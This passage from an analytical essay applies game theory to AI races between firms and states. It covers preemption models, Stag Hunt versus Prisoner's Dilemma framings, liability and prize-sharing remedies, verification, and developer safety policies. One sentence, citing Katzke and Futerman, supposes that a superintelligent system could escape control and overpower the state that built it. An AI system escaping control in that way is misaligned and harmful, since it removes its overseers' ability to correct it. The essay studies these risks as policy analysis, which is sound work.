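Tan finds support for his model in recent history. The race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning about extinction, and in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI. This is weak evidence that D cancels, because the race would also have sped up if developers expected others to bear the loss, if they did not believe the warnings, or if the prize had grown.

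Growiec and Prettner, in a paper Tan cites, give another reason why greater danger may not lead to more caution. They argue that people who think the world may end soon care less about the future and so invest less in preventing the disaster. Tan's result does not depend on this, because it holds however patient the players are.

### Why nuclear deterrence is different

Many people expect a shared catastrophe to restrain rivals because nuclear weapons seem to have done so. Tan explains the difference with the same kind of calculation. Let π now be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. A country that does not strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero. The prize needed to justify a first strike is then

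(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With the example's numbers, this is 122, the same as the leader's break-even threshold. When waiting is safe, the ordinary NPV test gives the right answer, and a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive, with a doubling of D raising the threshold to 233. The ability to retaliate raises it much further. If a first strike had only a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 9,100.

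In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that mutually assured destruction in the AGI race is "merely a baseline condition" and no longer a deterrent. He says nobody would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but two countries might race to build one if each feared defeat more than the explosion.

Tan gives the two cases different baselines, which makes the comparison less direct. A country that waits in the nuclear case faces an enemy that has not attacked, while a player that waits in the AGI race faces a rival that has deployed. If the AGI rival also held back, waiting would be worth zero, as in the nuclear case, and the threshold would be the same 122. If the nuclear enemy were certain to attack, waiting would not be safe. Tan's comparison shows that each nuclear power can give the other a strong reason to hold back by threatening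 to retaliate. He assumes that nobody could retaliate against a country with AGI.

### Believing oneself the safer party

So far the two players have been equally likely to deploy safely. Suppose instead that one of them puts its own safety level at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8. Leading is still worth −20, but following is now worth −200, because the rival is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. When S is zero, the advantage of leading is

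π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival) = 90 − 10 + 100 = 180

Tan calls the last term, 100, the "saviour premium". It is larger than the prize minus the investment, which is 90. This player would deploy even if there were no prize, because deploying would be worth −110 and letting the rival deploy would be worth −200.

A much smaller difference in safety would be enough. If the player thought it was one percentage point safer than its rival, the premium would be 10, which would cover the entire investment. With any larger difference, it would deploy even if it earned nothing from doing so, so slight overconfidence in its own safety could change its decision.

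In this case D no longer cancels, but a larger D encourages deployment instead of discouraging it. Doubling D doubles the saviour premium to 200. The players most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the strongest motive to go first, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for a group in which anyone can act alone to follow its most optimistic member.

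He also describes the motive as benevolent, but the formula includes only the player's own loss. A completely selfish player would have just as strong a motive, and one that cared as much about the other player's loss as its own would put the premium at 200 instead of 100.

Each player can believe it is the safer one. If each thinks its own safety level is 0.9 and the other's is 0.8, at least one is wrong, yet both see an advantage of 180 in going first. If the true level is 0.8 for both, the winner of the race gets 80 − 200 − 10 = −130.

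Tan cites examples of this reasoning from Dario Amodei, who argues that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk, who presents his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that AGI led by the United States is the best protection against an authoritarian version. These statements show that developers use the argument, but not that it drives their decisions, since a company interested only in profit would also have good reason to make it.

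The formula can also favor following, a case Tan does not discuss. A player that puts its own safety level at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.9 gets −130 from leading and −100 from following, so it is better off letting the rival lead. This suggests an exception to his claim about warning shots. An accident at a rival's laboratory would strengthen the motive to go first, as he says, but an accident at a player's own laboratory might persuade that player to hold back.

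### What the results depend on

The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the example from the point of view of one player.

| Change to the example | Leading | Following | Smallest prize for which leading is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −20 | −100 | 11 |
| The follower gets a tenth of the prize | −29 | −91 | 14 |
| A catastrophe caused by the rival costs the player 600 | −20 | −60 | 56 |
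| A catastrophe caused by the rival costs the player nothing | −20 | 0 | 122 |
| The rival's safety level is 0.8 | −20 | −200 | No prize needed |
| The player's own safety level is 0.8 | −130 | −100 | 138 |

D cancels only if each player expects the same loss whoever deploys. This requires the two players to be equally safe, and a catastrophe to hurt a player equally whether that player or the rival causes it. Anything that shelters the follower makes the leader take some of the loss into account.

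The two players' losses do not have to be equal, although Tan lists equal losses among his assumptions. Suppose one player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and the other 200. Each player's own loss still cancels out of its own comparison, and the preemption threshold is 11 for both. But deployment would be worth +60 to the player who would lose 200, so only the other would be racing despite a negative value.

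D also cancels out when the follower gets part of the prize, whatever the follower's share. But the preemption threshold rises with that share, without limit as it approaches one half, so the suicide region is wide only if the winner takes most of the prize.

The planner's threshold of 233 assumes two exposed players with equal losses. Tan correctly argues that D would also cancel in a race with more players, because it would appear in every player's payoff, but the planner's threshold would rise with the number of people exposed. With ten players who would each lose 1,000, it would be about 1,122, a hundred times the preemption threshold.

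All these results also assume that the rival will deploy if the player does not. Models that let rivals respond to each other do not always end in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a high enough risk of disaster can rule out perpetual racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm facing a high risk prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

### Does it matter how many firms are racing?

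In Tan's model, safety depends only on how long the players wait. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead let each firm choose how to divide limited resources, such as money and computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a firm's AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it slows the firm down and so makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they still race even though AGI becomes so unsafe that achieving it has a negative expected value for the winner.

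In the running example, suppose two firms would each spend enough on safety to reach a level of 0.95, but five firms would reach only 0.90. Being first would be worth 95 − 50 − 10 = +35 with two firms and −20 with five. None of the five would gain by dropping out, because the other four would carry on and a catastrophe would still hit the firm that left. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three economists, gave the same explanation in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Firms will suffer the catastrophe whether or not they compete, she said, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

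She and her co-authors thus reach Tan's central conclusion with a different model, which makes it more credible that a race can continue despite a negative value. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms in this model decide once and for all. Like Tan's players, the firms cannot respond to a rival's slowing down by slowing down themselves.

In an earlier model, from a 2025 paper, Mattias Polborn, another of the paper's economists, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Each player chooses how far to relax its safety restrictions, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. When the prize is small compared with the loss, the danger is generally greatest with two players. If each player's chance of winning is proportional to the power of its technology, making that technology 1% more powerful raises the chance by about 0.25 percentage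 points with two equal players, but by only 0.09 points with ten. The extra danger to the player's own survival is the same in both cases, so players have less reason to be reckless when there are more competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, again finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. In this model, every laboratory adds to the total danger. When one of three equal laboratories considers speeding up, it therefore counts only a third of the danger that someone setting a binding rule for all three would count. With ten laboratories, it counts only a tenth. Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous seems to depend on whether the danger comes from the most reckless project alone or from all the projects together. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI.

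Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize and how much from each laboratory ignoring the danger it adds for the others. In the starting scenario, three laboratories race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the pace that was best for them jointly, this stage would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Competition accounts for about 65% of the difference, and neglect of the shared danger for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead, the share due to competition falls to 44%. These shares are averages, because the split depends on which cause Gan removes first. The starting figures are assumptions, not forecasts, but the results suggest that making developers pay for the harm they cause would leave much of the problem unsolved.

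### What would make the firms more careful?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive their policy results from the choice between speed and safety. A firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer approach, if its rivals believe the commitment. The rivals then have less need to hurry, so they slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

A limit on computing power could increase the risk from AGI when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, on average. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous.

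Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. This would probably be very good for the largest companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and, in the model, encouraging private firms to take more care. The Harris School of Public Policy says Switzerland is developing something similar. The paper finds that each of these measures improves welfare only in some circumstances, so a government would need to know which kind of market it faces.

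The model may also explain why the heads of AI companies keep investing billions of dollars in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that requests for regulation need not be purely public-spirited. A firm that would lose by slowing down alone may gain from a rule that slows everyone, because it can then spend more on safety without falling behind.

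## Can rivals hold back, and what would help them?

Rivals who would all suffer the same catastrophe can hold back if each is confident enough that the others will. In the running example, deploying against a rival who waits is worth −20 and waiting is worth zero, so neither player wants to break a joint pause. The pause is fragile, though, because a player who expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying too. Rivals can make the pause more secure by giving each other more reason for trust, or by accepting rules that make deploying first less rewarding.

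### The choice before anyone has deployed

Tan compares leading with following, and somebody deploys in both cases. To include the possibility that nobody does, suppose each of two players decides once whether to deploy, without knowing the other's choice. If both deploy, each pays the investment of 10 and has an even chance of winning the prize. The danger is still one in ten, assuming only the winner's system matters. Each player's expected value is then 45 − 100 − 10 = −65.

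The table gives player A's result first and player B's second.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **A deploys** | −20, −100 | −65, −65 |

A does better by waiting if B waits (0 against −20) and by deploying if B deploys (−65 against −100). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria (outcomes where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice). Both players wait in one and deploy in the other.

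Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it without help gets nothing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Trust cannot solve a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because a player who was sure the other would hold back would take advantage of it. In a Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too.

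The example is a Stag Hunt because deployment has a negative private value. If the technology were safer, the game would change.

| Safety level (π) | What the players face |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Waiting is better whatever the rival does |
| 0.2 to 0.918 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.918 to 0.962 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Above 0.962 | Deploying is better whatever the rival does, and both gain even if both deploy |

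At a safety level of 0.95, for instance, a player who deploys alone gets +35 and leaves its rival with −50, while if both deploy, each gets −12.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would prefer a joint pause but each would break it. Safety research can therefore make restraint harder for a time. If ten years of research brings the level to 0.9, as assumed earlier, the dilemma would last from about year 11 to year 14.

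Two firms with assets of 50 each, by contrast, could lose so little that they would have no reason to want a joint pause. Each would get +75 by deploying alone and about +30 if both deployed. The Stag Hunt describes governments, or executives who count their own deaths as a loss, better than it describes companies that care only about profit.

### How much trust is enough?

Let q be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is then worth −100(1 − q), and deploying is worth −20q − 65(1 − q). The two are equal when

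q = 35 / 55 ≈ 0.64

so a player should wait only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will. Someone who thought the rival equally likely to wait or deploy would expect −50 from waiting and −42.5 from deploying. Game theorists describe deploying as "risk dominant" here, because it is the better choice at even odds, although both players would prefer the outcome in which both wait.

A worse catastrophe makes waiting easier in this game. If D doubles to 2,000, the confidence a player needs that the rival will wait falls from 64% to 23%. The expected loss cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting only when the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might wait, a player must count the loss, because deploying creates a danger that might not otherwise exist.

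Fear of defeat makes a joint pause harder to reach. Suppose that losing the race costs a player 100, on top of missing the prize, whenever the rival deploys safely. The required confidence that the rival will wait rises to 80%. A joint pause would still be stable, because deploying against a rival who waits is still worth −20. Trust is also harder with more rivals. If each of five rivals is independently 80% likely to wait, the chance that all of them do is only 33%.

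A government can therefore enter a race because it has misjudged its opponent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But in the United States, a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If China's leaders are playing a Stag Hunt, such statements give them a reason to deploy, whether or not the Americans mean what they say.

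### How a race starts anyway

A player that prefers leading to following may never deploy unless it also expects its rival to deploy soon. Tan builds this expectation into his model by treating the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts this with models of the period before a race, when the players can still choose whether to start one.

The prospect of a safer technology could create the expectation by itself. Suppose both players know that the example technology will eventually be safe enough for both to deploy it. A player who deploys a month before the other gets the whole prize instead of an even chance of it, but takes a slightly higher risk. At a safety level of 0.95, the larger chance of the prize raises the player's expected payoff by nearly 48, while the lost month of research lowers it by only about 1. The rival can work this out too, so it has a reason to deploy a month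 earlier still. On the same research timetable, repeating this reasoning moves deployment back to a safety level of about 0.29, after only a year and a half of research, when another month of research is worth as much as the larger chance of the prize.

If the safety level were stuck at 0.9, this reasoning could not begin, because nobody would want to deploy at any later date. Real governments are unlikely to follow the argument all the way back, since each would have to be sure the other was doing the same. Still, a pause that suits everyone today can fail because of what people expect in ten years.

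Whether rivals can hold back depends heavily on how much they gain by going first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, the threat that one will jump ahead leaves the leader no better off than the follower. But if the gain from jumping ahead is small enough, both can wait and adopt late, which is best for them jointly. In the example, the gain is large because the winner takes the whole prize.

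### Is the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Researchers who model the race between the United States and China disagree about which game it is, mostly because they make different assumptions about the size of the shared loss. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, allows for both games. In its model, each of two countries chooses a steady or an accelerated programme. One of them is certain to build AGI, so neither can prevent it by holding back. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A steady country has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one.

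Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the same pattern as a Stag Hunt, if c is larger. If A is 100, B is zero and x is 0.2, the left-hand side is 30. The countries can then sustain a steady pace if they believe that acceleration would cost each of them more than 30.

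In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, a joint steady pace is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is what a country earns per round if both are steady, and F is what it earns if it alone accelerates. Suppose c is 20, so that the one-shot game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If p is 0.9, the steady pace has to earn only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, it has to earn 10 more. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and it may fail early if accelerating also produces better products along the way.

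*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, a rival might go to war to stop the project, a system that escaped control could overpower the state that built it, and the few people who controlled the system could overthrow a democracy. A country that believed all this would not want to build superintelligence if it trusted its rival not to build it either.

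Their payoff table seems to contain an error. Read in the usual order, it gives a country 2 for cooperating alone and 0 for defecting alone, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever its rival did. Swapping the two numbers gives the game they describe, in which each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if they race. A country should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. If joint cooperation were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50%. This supports their claim that verification can be far from perfect when a race is much worse than a pause, but the example technology's 64% shows that the requirement can also be demanding.

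One illustration shows how little suspicion it can take to start a race. Suppose a country sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build it if the country holds back. It considers the rival building it just as bad as losing control. If the country cares only about survival, it will build. It would hold back if it could be persuaded that the chance of its rival building was below 10%.

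*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds differences between the two countries. In its model, each country either races or pauses, and racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe. Both pause when the cost of catastrophe is high enough and race when it is low, with the temptation to race greatest if they are nearly level. Between these extremes there can be a Stag Hunt, or a case where the leader pauses but the laggard still races because it sees a chance to overtake.

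They also find that a pause is rational in more cases when both countries are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, because neither can count on winning. They cite expert warnings and polls as evidence that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Such polls show that the public is worried, but they are weaker evidence of how the leaders who would make the decision compare a catastrophe with defeat.

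*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each country sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated decisions and the option of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes a growing risk of disaster for both sides. As in the other models, the risk of a shared loss can support restraint if the players believe in that risk and do not already expect a race.

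### Shared losses in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people often fail to prevent a shared loss even when cooperating would leave them better off. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups would reach a target when every member stood to lose from missing it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design, in which each of six players received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, players kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

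A player who gave a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each player would keep an average of €36 at the lowest risk and €4 at the highest. At the highest risk, players would clearly keep more by cooperating, but only about half the groups reached the target. Across the whole experiment, most groups failed.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people do not know how much cooperation they need. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. The others knew only a range,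 and a computer picked the number from that range after they had decided how much to contribute.

The theory predicts a sudden collapse in contributions as the range widens. Withholding one expensive chip saves a player €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the chip would have earned them. If the range is w chips wide, withholding the chip also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if 15/w is more than 0.95, which means w must be below about 15.8.

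| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group was certain to suffer it. Players still promised to contribute when the range was wide, but they did so mostly to encourage others, and many broke their promises.

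For a new technology, the comparable unknown is how powerful a system can become before it endangers everyone. If that point could lie anywhere in a wide range, making a system slightly more powerful adds little to the expected loss and may bring a definite advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the uncertainty that favours a pause is a different one, about whether racing could succeed. An uncertain danger threshold may still be better than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

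These results are only a rough guide to how states or firms would behave. The students played anonymously for small sums, could not punish anyone and made their real decision once, after five practice rounds. Governments can monitor each other, negotiate for years and impose sanctions. But restraint by one country cannot cancel a dangerous deployment by another, whereas a generous student could make up for a selfish one.

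### What developers have promised

Two leading AI companies have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

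This fits the Stag Hunt fairly well, since the company promises restraint until a rival stops holding back. The condition about overall risk also follows Tan's logic that a danger a rival has already created is no reason to hold back. That logic is weaker if both systems remain in use. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding the second would raise the total risk from 10% to 19%.

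Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 committed the company to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

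The change fits Tan's race better than the Stag Hunt, because it is based on what Anthropic expects its rivals to do rather than on a particular release. That expectation may be right, especially if those rivals bear little of the loss. The provision for delay fits another part of Tan's account, in which a leader can consider the risk on its merits if it knows nobody else can deploy soon. But a developer that delays only when it is ahead will not slow down in a close race, which is when Roussel and colleagues find the temptation strongest.

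Both policies are weak commitments because each company can rewrite its own. Katzke and Futerman think a public promise mainly puts a player's credibility at stake, and that no realistic promise between states could outweigh a threat to their survival.

### Charging whoever deploys

Tan's first remedy is a charge that falls only on the party that deploys. The follower does not pay it, so unlike D it does not cancel out. If the deployer must pay P when its system causes a catastrophe, and the loser gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes

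(I + (1 − π)P) / π

In the example, a charge of D (1,000) raises the threshold from 11 to 122. This is the leader's break-even prize, so the charge eliminates the suicide region. A charge of 2D raises the threshold to 233, the social planner's figure. With n exposed parties, matching the planner's threshold would require a charge of nD. For a prize of 100, any charge above 800 would make following better than leading.

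Tan's "double liability rule" requires a charge of 2D because neither player receives the money in his model. If the deployer paid it to the other player as compensation, a charge of D would be enough to reach the planner's threshold, because the deployer would then bear both players' losses and the other player would bear none. This works only if the other player can still collect after the disaster.

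Since nobody could collect after extinction, Tan wants developers to hand over collateral before they deploy. An independent custodian could hold it in escrow, or the developer could issue a catastrophe bond, which sets money aside in a separate legal entity. The developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

He accepts that nobody could post collateral of twice the cost of global ruin. But his formula multiplies the collateral by the probability of catastrophe, while under his proposed trigger anyone who deploys without a certificate is certain to lose it. The collateral can therefore be much smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 200 would have the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000, and any certain loss above 80 would stop a race for the prize of 100.

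The scheme would then depend mostly on the certificate. To match the planner's standard, the certifier would have to refuse any system with a safety level below 0.957, but it could not reliably tell 0.95 from 0.96. Someone would also need the power to take the money. A government can do this to companies in its own country, but no authority can demand collateral from both the United States and China. Barrett and Dannenberg mention trade restrictions as a substitute that has worked between states. Such restrictions helped enforce the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer.

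A charge that binds only one side could still stop the race. Suppose A alone faces a charge of 1,000 if its system causes a catastrophe. Deploying is then worth −120 to A if B waits and −115 if B deploys, so A does better by waiting in both cases. B can see this and waits too, because deploying alone is worth −20 to B. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about any commitment strong enough to make one player cooperate whatever the other does.

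The case for A binding itself depends on B also believing that deployment has a negative expected value. At a safety level of 0.95, for example, B would get +35 by deploying while A stood by.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize, for example through a treaty with a "windfall clause" that redistributes the profits from AGI. The share that reaches the planner's threshold is

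S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D) = 100 / 210 ≈ 0.476

The same share eliminates the suicide region. With that share and a prize of 233, leading and following are both worth zero, so the two players together break even. If D doubles, the required share rises only to 0.488. For the prize of 100, any share above 0.444 stops the race.

Combining the two remedies makes each less extreme. The table shows pairs that reach the planner's threshold in the example.

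| Charge if the deployer causes a catastrophe | Share of the prize for the loser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% |
| 500 | 35.7% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 0% |

Making the winner pay would be difficult, since a winner as dominant as Tan expects could ignore a treaty. If the loser thought there was only an 80% chance of payment, the winner would have to promise almost 60% of the prize to have the same effect. Exchanging ownership stakes before anyone succeeds might be more credible, at least between companies. It is harder to see how two countries could divide military dominance.

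Tan argues that it may be wise to set the share too high, because delay causes a limited loss, while the loss from ruin may be unlimited. But too high a share can block a deployment that would benefit the players overall. If the prize were 300, deployment would be worth +60 to the two players together, but with 60% going to the follower it would be worth −2 to the leader, and each player would wait for the other. Delay also causes irreversible losses if the technology would have saved lives.

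### Verification and the last-minute sprint

In a Stag Hunt, monitoring only has to reassure each side that the other is waiting, since neither wants to cheat if the other waits. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it has to deter cheating. At a safety level of 0.95, secret deployment is worth +35 if the rival doesn't notice in time, but −12.5 if the rival notices in time to deploy as well. Cheating therefore has a negative expected value once the chance of timely detection is above about 74%.

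Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting a superintelligence project because they expect it to need enormous data centres, which other countries could observe from outside. Inspectors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could also help. They say arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal other military secrets. They think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because such a project would look different from ordinary civilian AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

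Tan expects verification to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a leader that can see its rival is years away can wait until deployment is worthwhile. But he fears it will increase that pressure near the end, when a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

By Tan's own formula, though, a laggard whose system is less safe than the leader's may do better to lose. If the laggard's safety level is 0.8 and the leader's is 0.9, rushing is better only if defeat would harm the laggard by more than about 33, in addition to the missed prize. If the laggard's level were only 0.5, that harm would have to exceed 400. A last-minute sprint is therefore most likely when the laggard's system is almost as safe as the leader's, or the laggard thinks it is, or when the laggard regards defeat as a disaster in itself. Tan recommends combining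 verification with prize-sharing because a laggard that is sure of a share has less to fear from losing.

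## Which other rules could decide, and what do they cost?

The main alternatives to the NPV test would all reject the example technology at a safety level of 0.9 if nobody else were about to deploy it. They matter more when a technology passes the test, because some of them would still delay or forbid it. Most of them change only the value a party puts on deployment, so they do little to stop a race.

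### Waiting in order to learn

An ordinary NPV test compares deploying now with never deploying. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this comparison omits the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. For the first ten years, the dam would be worth 10 more than the wild valley. After that it will be worth either 30 more or 30 less, with equal odds, and by then the government will know which.

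The later gains and losses average zero, so building now is worth +10. Waiting, and building only if the dam turns out to be the better use, is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15. The government in this example is risk-neutral, and it waits because it can still flood the valley later but can't restore it after flooding.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their opening example, a $1,600 factory would make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal odds. At a 10% discount rate, building today passes the usual test, with an NPV of $600. But the firm should wait a year and build only if the price rises, because that plan has an NPV of $773.

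In the running example, waiting is worthwhile partly because safety improves. If research raises the safety level π from 0.9 to 0.95, the value of deploying rises from −20 to +35 before discounting. The table extends the earlier research timetable, in which ten years of work bring π to 0.9, and discounts values at 3% back to the end of those ten years.

| Further years of research | Safety level | Value when deployed | Present value |
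|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −20 | −20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | +35 | +32 |
| 10 | 0.99 | +79 | +59 |
| 20 | 0.999 | +89 | +49 |

A party with no rivals does best to wait about ten years, although the technology would pass the NPV test after one.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody makes the technology safer. Suppose the 0.9 is an average, and the design is equally likely to have a safety level of 0.99 or 0.81. If researchers can find out which, the party will deploy the design at 0.99, for a value of +79, and refuse it at 0.81. Before the party knows the answer, the expected value of this plan is 39.5.

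An analyst can count the harm done by delay, such as deaths the technology would have prevented, as a yearly loss from waiting. If that loss were more than about 4.7 units a year, waiting three years would be better than waiting ten, but deploying at once would still be worth −20. Including the harm of delay therefore shortens the best wait, but it does not make a technology worth deploying now if it wasn't already.

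### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can also adopt a technology in some sectors before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

Society learns about the danger as time passes. If the danger is real, it shows itself at a steady average rate, so each year without any sign of it lowers the probability that it is real. In the paper's example, that probability starts at 20%. By the paper's formula, it falls to about 8% after twenty such years and 3% after forty.

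A risk-neutral planner should let a sector switch when the extra output exceeds the expected loss. With the example's assumption that the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the current probability of danger, λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would appear, and η is the chance that a sector could not switch back. ρ is the planner's discount rate, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. The bracketed term is the present value of being stuck with a harmful technology forever.

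Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% with the old technology, a one-in-two chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times output. A real danger would take an average of 20 years to appear. The table shows when sectors should switch according to their formula.

| Growth with the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
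| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The better technology starts spreading sooner but takes longer to reach everyone. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector stuck with the faster-growing one faces faster-growing losses. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of a loss that grows by 2.6% a year is about 71 times its first-year amount, compared with 500 times for a loss that grows by 3.8%. This result holds only if the damage exceeds the sector's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

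Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. When Acemoglu and Lensman set each firm's share at the square root of the full damage multiple, so that a firm causing damage of four times its output bears only twice its output, the last sectors switch in about year 31 or 40 instead of year 43 or 59. Sectors that should wait may also adopt first. For example, disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems. If regulators can't set such a tax, they can bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a longer track record.

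These dates are illustrative and depend heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. A more serious limitation here is that, in the model, a disaster harms only the sectors that have adopted the technology. Gradual adoption is a good precaution against fraud or unreliable software, where the harm rises with use, but it gives little protection if the first powerful system could ruin everyone.

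### The case for trying it early

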